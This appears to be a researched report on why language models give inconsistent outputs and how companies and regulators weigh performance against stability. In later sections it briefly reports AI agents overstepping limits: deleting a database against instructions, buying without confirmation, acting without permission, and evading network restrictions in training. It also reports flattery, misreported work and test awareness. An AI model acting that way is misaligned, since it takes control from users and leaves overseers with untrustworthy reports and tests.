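| Mistral Medium | watsonx.ai | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | watsonx.ai | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

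Khatchadourian and Franco recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and classify gpt-oss-120b as non-compliant. They conclude that inconsistency in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture".

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The lowest score, 12.5%, is two matching runs out of 16 and has a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36%, while the interval for 16 out of 16 starts at 80.6%. The perfect scores are still uncertain, because a model that departs from its usual text once in 20 runs would produce 16 matching runs about 44% of the time. Small samples also make the figures vary. At temperature 0.2, Qwen's answers about the annual reports were identical in 56% of runs with requests sent one at a time, 94% with four sent at once, and 56% with 16.

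The evidence that consistency falls steadily as models get larger is weak. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, matched the small models on two of the three tasks. On the third it gave identical answers in 12 of 16 runs. By Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used for their main comparison, two equally consistent models would show a gap that large about one time in ten. At temperature 0.2, Llama and Qwen had the same score. Mistral Medium was clearly less consistent than the small models on the annual reports, but Mistral has not published the model's size. The trend therefore depends heavily on gpt-oss-120b.

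The gpt-oss-120b model differs from the small models in more than size. It is a reasoning model, and it uses only part of its parameters at each step. It ran on IBM's cloud, as Granite did, while Qwen ran on a local machine. Even two models on the same cloud service can run on different numbers of processors and under different loads. A fairer test of size would have compared gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model of the same design, on the same servers.

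The measure is also strict enough to count two database queries as different when they differ only by a space and return the same total. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose comparing only the properties that the next step of a process uses. By that test, the two queries are equivalent, but two loan decisions that differ by one word, "approve" or "reject", are not. The measure is lenient in that it ignores correctness, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge.

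### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

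Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many cores. To use the chip fully, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits each sum. He's team got identical results when they repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times with the same batch, but different results when they calculated one row of a table alone and then as part of a larger batch. Users cannot see how many other people are sending requests, so the model seems to them to vary at random.

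Most of these tiny differences have no effect on the text. But if one token has a probability of 41.2% and another 41.1%, a small rounding change can reverse their order, so the model picks a different token and generates the rest of its answer from there. He's team asked the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

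He's team then replaced the software for the affected calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, whereas only about 8% of the original answers had matched the most common one. By the IBM study's rule, this model would have moved from the bottom tier to the top with no change to its parameters. This is strong evidence against treating inconsistency as a fixed property of large models.

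LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of variation. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, now have modes meant to remove this variation. Without such a mode, it can change a model's answers. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on SGLang changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

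Making output repeatable slows the software down. He and colleagues needed 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with an improved version of their software, compared with 26 seconds with the standard one. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings on two larger models, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed repeatable output to a server handling ten ordinary requests cut the server's total speed by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower software. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly reserve the repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

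These modes also do not work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens stayed identical when the server changed the batch, split a prompt into pieces or reused earlier calculations. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the repeatable modes passed every test. With Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, all four modes they tried failed some comparisons of every kind. Their own software, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than the standard settings. This test is stricter than the one IBM used, because a difference in raw scores does not always change the text.

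### What belongs to the server and what to the model

A simple calculation separates the two contributions. Let r be the chance that rounding changes the choice of any one token, and n the number of tokens in the output. If r is the same at every token, the chance that two runs stay identical to the end is

(1 − r)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance (r) of differing between runs, a 50-token output repeats 95% of the time and a 1,000-token output only 37% of the time. If the server always adds numbers in the same order, r is zero and every output repeats, whatever the model. Otherwise, r depends partly on how often the model gives two tokens nearly equal probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, and that their accuracy varied more than other models' across 12 combinations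 of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that accuracy on a hard maths test varied by up to 9% across those settings, and that reasoning models' answers nearly always diverged within about the first 100 tokens. The 2025 paper recommends storing numbers at higher precision when repeatability matters.

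At temperature zero, then, the variation starts in the serving system, and the model determines how much of it appears in the text. The IBM results are consistent with this. Database queries are short and have a strict form, and four of the five models repeated them perfectly. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, reasons at length even when its final answer is short.

Size can still affect stability indirectly, because a model too large for one GPU has to combine partial sums from several. Xin and colleagues point out that the software chooses how to combine them according to how much data the batch sends. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this source of variation. The variation is an engineering problem, though, and their method made the output of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 independent of the batch on four GPUs.

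Small models also give inconsistent outputs. On standard vLLM, changing the batch left 177 of 296 comparisons identical for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 70 for the smaller Gemma model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave distinct outputs in about 9% of runs at temperature zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so in about 24%. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency in small models even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

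Above temperature zero, the random choice of words adds far more variation than rounding. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run in the drift study gave a new answer. Users cannot avoid this variation with reasoning models whose provider fixes the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5.5 answered the same question twice in June 2026. Both final answers were correct and equal in value, but the derivations differed.

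### Same decision, different steps

An agent that calls software tools can make the same decision every time but take different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two sets of invented cases. In one set, agents had to deal with faulty financial data, such as a negative trade price, by fixing the record, quarantining it or passing it to a person. For each model, the table shows the share of cases in which every run reached the same decision, and the share in which every run called the same tools in the same order.

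| Model | Where it ran | Runs per case | Same decision | Same order of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Local machine | 8 | 94% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Local machine | 8 | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google's servers | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's servers | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 (25 cases, others 50) | Anthropic's servers | 3 | 64% | 20% |

The gap between 84% and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4 can matter in practice. In the case with the negative price, it chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool that passes the case to a person in only one. Someone who checked only the decisions would have seen perfect consistency. A different order of steps can be harmless, though, for instance when an agent looks up two independent facts.

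The models were not tested under equal conditions. The local models were run more times than the hosted ones, which gave them more chances to differ. If a model gives one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%. Qwen still did best on the order of tool calls. But the local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the Claude models ran at Anthropic's default temperature because the test program failed to send the setting. The program also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read a model's answer, which may have made some models look more consistent than they were.

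The two local models make the best comparison because they ran in the same program with the same temperature, seed and number of runs. gpt-oss-20b was less consistent than Qwen, as gpt-oss-120b was in the IBM study. Some of the larger model's inconsistency may therefore come from the model family and not from its size or IBM's cloud. The variation in gpt-oss-20b's output also qualifies the observation in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeats itself exactly. Either gpt-oss-20b is an exception or something else in the set-up varied between runs.

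A model can also be consistent by doing nothing. In the other set of cases, where agents had to investigate suspicious transactions, IBM's Granite 3.3 scored 100% on both measures but never called a tool, so Khatchadourian lists it separately.

Newer models show the same gap. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs reached its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path when the comparison included the inputs to each tool. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. However, its search of past repairs found nothing in the first run, while a different search phrase in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. These figures count individual runs, so they are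 not comparable with the 84% and 26% above, which count whole cases.

Two small general models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated everything exactly in a separate test that required the same four tool calls in every case. This fits the proposal by Mikaelson and colleagues that a model is steady when a situation leaves only one rule to follow. The result supports narrowing the job, but it can't show whether a smaller model does the job more steadily than a larger one, because no large model took the test. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian warns that his earlier records can't support a ranking of model designs because they differ in providers, settings and numbers of runs.

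### Updates that users do not choose

A hosted model can change while its customers' own software stays the same. The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around its code. These marks are easy for a person to delete, but they would have broken a program that ran the answers automatically.

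A provider's own tests can miss a change in a model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its pre-release test results had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

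Behaviour can also change without a new model. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's report of 17 September 2025 that Claude had produced random anomalies. The cause was a fault in the compiled code that selects tokens, and it affected only certain batch sizes. A test that used only other batch sizes would not have found it.

Some providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents silent updates until the provider withdraws that version. This protection can be brief, as Sarkar found when models disappeared within weeks of his reproducibility test.

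A company that downloads a model's weights (another name for its parameters) can keep them for as long as it likes, which preserves the model's flaws as well as its strengths. Google withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio service in November 2025, after reports that the model invented facts and that people who were not developers were using it. Anyone who already had the weights could go on using them, but their copies still had the flaws that led Google to act.

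Frozen weights do not guarantee identical text either. He et al. note that a different GPU or software version can give different numbers, and their fix removes variation only within one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes software that gets identical results on different GPUs by using only operations that they all round the same way. Without such software, a bank that wants to rerun a decision in three years has to keep the weights, the serving software and the same type of processor. Mandl et al. suggest the cheaper alternative of saving the input, the settings, the steps taken and the result of each check, so that an auditor can see, without rerunning the model, why the bank accepted a decision.

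This control comes from holding the weights, not from a model's size or specialisation. A company can freeze a large general model with public weights, while a specialised model that a vendor hosts can change as easily as ChatGPT. Small models make control cheaper. Xin and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100 processors, while the 8-billion-parameter model in the Vosti tests ran on one H200.

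### A specialised model in a new hospital

A fixed model can still fail when the conditions it is used in change. Epic, an American company whose patient-record software many hospitals use, sells a specialised model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it from the records of about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. The model is a statistical formula, not a language model, so the same patient data always produce the same score.

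*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve, which measures how well its scores separate patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the paper examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

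Part of the gap may come from measurement, since hospitals and researchers define sepsis and its starting time differently. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), also from Michigan, found that the model scored much better when the researchers included predictions from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. This suggests another likely reason for the gap, which is that the model was partly picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as the tests they ordered. A model that depends on such signs may do worse in a hospital where doctors order tests at different times, and it gives little help to a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

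By the measures in this reference, Epic's model was perfectly consistent but not robust. The vendor's test scores did not reveal the problem because they came from other patients and a different way of measuring. The regulatory contest is a milder example from language models, as RegGenome's specialised training helped much less with categories it had not covered. Neither case shows that a general model would have performed better in the new setting, because nobody tested one on the Michigan patients and RegGenome's training still gave some advantage over the original general model.

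### What incident reports can show

News reports of AI agents' failures seem to offer direct evidence about general models in use. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three examples. The AI assistant of the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses advice that would have been illegal to follow.

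These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because such reports do not give the number of attempts. Three failures in 10,000 tasks would be a serious problem for most companies, while three in ten million might be better than human staff achieve. The count of failures is also incomplete, because a deleted database makes the news but even the customer may not notice when an agent wrongly refuses a refund.

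The amount of use also differs between kinds of model, so incident counts alone do not show which is safer. Suppose a general agent carries out a million tasks and fails badly on 0.01% of them, while a specialised one carries out 10,000 and fails badly on 0.1%. The general agent causes 100 incidents and the specialised one causes ten, although the specialised agent is ten times as likely to fail badly on any given task.

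These cases are also hard to label as specialised or general. The New York chatbot had the narrow job of advising businesses, so it is unclear whether its failure came from being a general model. In the Replit case, the model had tools and permission to change a live database. Tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion whatever model was giving the commands.

Surveys have a similar limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The result shows how widely people worry about errors and having to check for them, but not how often errors occur or which models make them.

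American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a target they can use because airlines record flight hours. A company can measure its agent's failure rate on a smaller scale by logging every task the agent attempts and checking a random sample of the results. If it checks n tasks and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so 30,000 checks with no failures would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 tasks. The logs also have to be complete, and agreement between them does not show that they are. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a case, and the records still agreed perfectly with one another.

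## How performance and stability are weighed when a model is chosen

Once a company has measured how often a model fails, it has to decide how many failures to accept in return for a lower bill or more completed tasks. It can estimate the cost of failures and choose the option with the lowest total cost, or it can set limits on failures that apply regardless of savings. Regulators and AI developers face the same choice.

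### Pricing errors and reviews

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put models on a single scale by giving every bad outcome a price. The average cost of a request is then

expected cost = C + w × L + E × P(error) + R × P(deferral)

C is the cost of running the model, L is the time it takes, and w is the cost of each second of waiting. E is what the company would pay to avoid one wrong answer. R is what it would pay to avoid one deferral, which in practice is the cost of having a person review the case.

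Suppose a specialised model answers 80% of cases, gets 1% of those answers wrong and defers the other 20% for review. A general model answers every case and gets 3% wrong. If an error costs E, a review costs R, and running costs and waiting are negligible, the specialised model costs an average of 0.008E + 0.2R per case and the general one costs 0.03E. The specialised model is cheaper when E is more than about nine times R. With a $5 review, the threshold is an error cost of about $45.

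The break-even point changes sharply with the general model's error rate.

| General model's error rate | When the specialised model is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5% | E is more than 4.8 times R |
| 3% | E is more than 9.1 times R |
| 2% | E is more than 16.7 times R |
| 1% | E is more than 100 times R |
| 0.8% or less | Never |

A new general model that cut errors from 3% to 1% would therefore reverse the choice for most buyers, much as GPT-4 ended BloombergGPT's lead within a year. The example also assumes reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of deferred cases wrong, the break-even point for the original models rises from 9.1 to 16.7 times R.

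Much of the specialised model's advantage comes from its ability to defer, which a general model might have too. Suppose the general model passes the fifth of cases it is least confident about to a person. Reviews then cost 0.2R for both models, and the general model costs less overall, whatever the cost of an error, if that fifth contains more than 73% of its mistakes. If its confidence ratings were random, the fifth would contain only 20% of them. The comparison therefore depends on the general model's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence ratings separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

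The price of an error, E, is often hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson calculate it for medical diagnosis from American malpractice lawsuits, using an average payout of about $500,000. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two-thirds of those lawsuits follow a real error. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or about 1 in 1,500. Multiplying this by the average payout gives a price of $333 per error. Elsewhere in the paper they give the price as about $1,000, or between $100 and $1,000.

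That range is wide enough to change the decision. If a doctor's review cost $20, the break-even price in the example would be about $182 an error, so the general model would be cheaper at $100 an error and the specialised one at $333. The estimate counts only what doctors and insurers pay. A hospital that included the harm to patients who never sue would use a higher figure.

### Where consistency enters the sum

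The formula has no term for consistency, which saves money only if someone can use it. Two models with the same error rate have the same expected cost, even if one always fails on the same requests and the other fails at random.

Model A, from the earlier example, succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while Model B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If an airline can tell in advance which tasks Model B will fail, it can send them to staff at an average cost of 0.3R per request, where R is the cost of a staff review. It can't predict Model A's failures in this way, so they cost an average of 0.2E per request, where E is the cost of an error. Model B is therefore cheaper when an error costs more than 1.5 times as much as a review, despite its lower benchmark score. For a yes-or-no decision, taking the majority of five independent answers would reduce Model A's error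 rate from 20% to about 6%, and Model B would then be cheaper only when an error cost more than about five times as much as a review.

Inconsistency can also cause harm itself, as when two customers in identical circumstances get opposite answers. Zellinger and Thomson let users add a price for any other event that matters to them, so an airline could price each pair of identical requests that get different outcomes. The chance of such a pair is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval. An agent that approves a request 60% of the time would therefore give the two requests different outcomes in 48% of identical pairs.

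### When the most powerful model is the cheapest

Zellinger and Thomson used their formula to compare six general models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The three reasoning models made far fewer errors than the other three, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. When waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were better value once an error cost more than $0.20, though the paper's abstract gives this figure as $0.01. If a worker spends five minutes redoing the task after an error, the error costs more than $0.20 at any wage above about $2 an hour. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, the reasoning models were generally better value once an error cost more than $10.

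They conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than computation. Even the best reasoning models cost between $0.01 and $0.10 per question. A free small model that made one more error in every 100 answers would save at most $0.10 per question, and errors costing more than $10 each would outweigh that saving. The 10-to-30-fold saving that Nvidia's researchers estimate for small models therefore matters most where errors are very cheap or volumes are very large.

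This is evidence for paying for performance, but it does not settle the choice between specialised and general models, because all six models were general and none could defer in this test. Zellinger and Thomson also extend their conclusion from mathematics to other work without testing it there. They exclude tasks where speed is critical, such as search on a shopping website, where customers leave if results take a fraction of a second too long. A small model's speed could outweigh its errors in such tasks.

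### Minimum standards before launch

A model that lowers average costs can still cause a rare, severe loss. Suppose an agent saves $2 on each of 100,000 requests but once deletes a customer's records, at a cost of $150,000. Using the agent still saves $50,000 overall, so it has the lower expected cost. The company may still refuse to use it, either because it doesn't trust its estimate of the damage or because the customer would bear much of that damage.

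Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard limit. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from an isolated trial into real use, much as an aircraft must be certified before entering service. These requirements would depend on the job. A customer-service agent might need minimum scores for consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter rules about operations that destroy data.

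Checking that an agent meets such a limit takes more testing than most benchmarks provide. An agent that breaks no safety rules on 26 tasks, the number of airline tasks in the Princeton study, could still have a true violation rate as high as about 11%.

Consistency limits have a similar problem. If a company requires an agent to succeed on a task in five out of five runs, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass about a third of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would fail about 23% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 30 runs separates the two better, because the weaker agent would pass 12% of the time and the stronger one 94%.

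The company would also need a minimum benchmark score, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify launching too early.

They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. A person who checks each result before using it can stop most errors. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, only 1% of the final results are wrong. Without the reviewer, the agent would need a 99% success rate to match this. Buyers seem to accept this distinction, because AI coding assistants have become widely used despite their imperfect reliability.

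The choice of limits can decide which kind of model qualifies. Larger models in the Princeton tests were generally safer but sometimes less consistent, so a strict limit on consistency could exclude a large model that would pass a limit on harm. Khatchadourian and Franco propose tiers for finance in which only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are approved for every regulated task, which in effect makes size the limit. Testing each model on the servers it will run on would be fairer.

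### Combining small and large models

A company can also use a cheap model for common cases and a stronger one for the rest. In a cascade, the cheap model tries every request first, and requests it answers with low confidence go to the stronger model. A router chooses a model before any has answered. This avoids paying for two answers to the same request, but the choice can't take an answer's quality into account. Routers are typically small language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

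Both can err by leaving a request with the cheap model when its answer is wrong, or by paying for the strong model when the cheap one would have been right. In the following invented example, a cascade handles 100 requests and passes 30 to the strong model.

| | 70 requests kept by the cheap model | 30 requests passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's answer is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Strong model's answer would be wrong | 2 | 3 |

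The cascade makes eight errors, five by the cheap model and three by the strong one. Half of the 30 requests passed on were unnecessary, since the cheap model had answered them correctly. Using the strong model for everything would produce five errors. Zellinger and Thomson express the general case with a formula:

cascade error = (1 − d) × e₁ + d × e₂ + Cov(D, strong model wrong) − Cov(D, cheap model wrong)

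Here d is the share of requests passed on, e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the cheap and strong models, and D is 1 if the cascade passes a request on and 0 otherwise. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two events tend to happen together. In the example, passing on 30 requests at random would give an expected error rate of 15.5%. The strong model's errors are slightly more common among the requests passed on, which adds 1.5 points. The cheap model's errors are much more common among them, which subtracts 9 points and gives an error rate of 8%.

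Suppose a call costs $0.001 for the cheap model and $0.02 for the strong one. The cascade then costs $0.007 per request, $0.013 less than the strong model alone, but makes three more errors per 100 requests. The strong model alone is the better choice if an error costs more than about $0.43.

Zellinger and Thomson found an even lower limit in practice. They paired a strong model, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 in turn. Each of these answered the question and estimated the chance that its answer was right, and the question passed to Qwen3 if the estimate fell below a cut-off. They set the cut-off on 250 difficult MATH questions and tested the cascade on 250 others. If waiting cost nothing, the strong model alone was generally better value once an error cost more than $0.10. The cascades did better when waiting was expensive because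 they avoided the slow model on many questions. When waiting cost $10 a minute, a cascade was worthwhile until an error cost about $1,000.

The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It was better value than the strong model alone in most of the situations tested, including when each error was assumed to cost $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70-billion version when each worked alone. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to the larger model's ability to detect its own mistakes. A cascade can also be more accurate than its strong model if the cheap model correctly answers questions that the strong one would get wrong, instead of passing them on.

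This exception warrants caution. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, although it had the correct answers to grade against, and the researchers think its grading had little effect on the result. At $10,000 an error, one extra mistake in 250 questions adds $40 to the average cost of a question, so the result may depend on very few questions. Although the researchers call Llama the "small" model, it has more parameters than the Qwen3 model it was helping, so the result is evidence for the value of good confidence estimates, not of small models.

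A cascade can also include people, who review the questions the models decline to answer. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) compares cascades in which only the last model can decline with ones in which earlier models can too. Models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so if a small model is very unsure, a large one will often be unsure as well, and calling it wastes money. Across six benchmarks, including medical and general-knowledge questions, letting earlier models decline raised the rate of unanswered questions by 4.1% on average but cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each review.

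These combinations rely on discrimination, which on GAIA had barely improved in recent models. They can also add inconsistency. If the cheap model's confidence in a request is close to the cut-off, the cascade may let that model answer one day and send the same request to a more expensive model the next day. The customer could then get different answers even if each model always gives the same answer. The Caltech experiments compared error, cost and waiting time, so they do not show how often this happens.

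Some combinations avoid the problem because the large model still makes every decision. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them in a single pass. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes specialised models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that do this and other jobs around a large general model. Its simulations suggest that drafting could make large models write up to 6.6 times faster for a single user. The 4-billion-parameter model for screening harmful requests came within one F1 point of the best open model for that job and flagged fewer than half as many harmless requests. The speeds are estimates because the chip that would run the small models, which the researchers are developing, does not exist yet.

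Developers also divide work between general models at different prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the more efficient Sol for everyday work. This gives customers a cheaper option without specialising either model.

### Legal and supervisory requirements

The EU's AI Act sets minimum standards for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The high-risk duties are now due to apply from December 2027.

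On a plain reading, the Article requires a consistent level of accuracy and robustness. It does not require identical text or limit a model's size or scope. A system that words its reasons differently each time could therefore comply if its decisions remained equally accurate. Producing identical text would not make a system compliant if an update had made it less accurate.

Other parts of the Act make a frozen model more attractive. A substantial modification to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the rules. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. A company that builds on a hosted model may not know what the next update will change, so a dated version or downloaded weights would make compliance easier. The Act also requires a system to be assessed against its intended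 purpose, so a system with a narrow purpose is easier to test, even if it uses a large general model.

In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to have models validated by people independent of their developers, to monitor them in use and to compare their predictions with actual outcomes. It applied the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors. All of this is easier with a model that stays the same between checks, whatever its size.

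Khatchadourian and Franco cite more recent statements from international and American financial authorities, including one from the Financial Stability Board about "consistent and traceable decision-making". They interpret these statements as a need for identical outputs, which favours the small models in their tests. This standard is stricter than the quoted phrase, which refers to decisions. A bank could make a decision traceable by saving the kind of record that Mandl and colleagues propose, even if a second run would use different words.

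American rules on medical devices deal with change most directly. The Food and Drug Administration allows the maker of an AI device to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and their risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally require a new application.

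The rule favours narrow devices, because their makers can list likely changes in advance and test each against a defined task. A device that relied on a hosted general model would be harder to fit into an authorised plan if the provider could change the model without notice. But the rule does not favour keeping a model unchanged. Epic's sepsis model was perfectly consistent and still performed poorly in Michigan. An authorised plan would let a maker retrain such a model on each hospital's patients, within limits agreed beforehand.

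### A release that OpenAI held back

Developers also have to weigh performance against stability when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release in late September.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. But the new model was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at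 explaining what it had done.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. An airline's refund agent might face this trade-off when the booking system rejects a refund. Stopping at once could leave the customer without money they are owed, while looking for another way to pay could break the airline's rules. Training that rewards persistence would help in some cases and cause harm in others, unless the model also learned when to ask a person.

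OpenAI treated the failure as a reason not to launch, even though the model had improved at finishing tasks. This resembles the hard limit Rabanser and colleagues recommend. But the press reports do not give the failure rates or the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around network restrictions during training.

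The case shows that a general model can become more capable and behave worse from one version to the next. Because it compares two versions of a general model, it does not show that a specialised model would have stayed within its limits. The problem was not mainly inconsistency, since a model could exceed its authority every time it met the same obstacle.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model followed users' directions more closely when it made slides, documents and spreadsheets. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The quoted passages state that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment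 tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released the model despite this decline on one measure of honesty.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens any launch standard that relies on tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises one. The newsletter argues that similar scores are therefore weaker evidence than they were for the previous model. A company that buys the model has the same problem with its own trials, and would need to keep checking samples of real work after launch.
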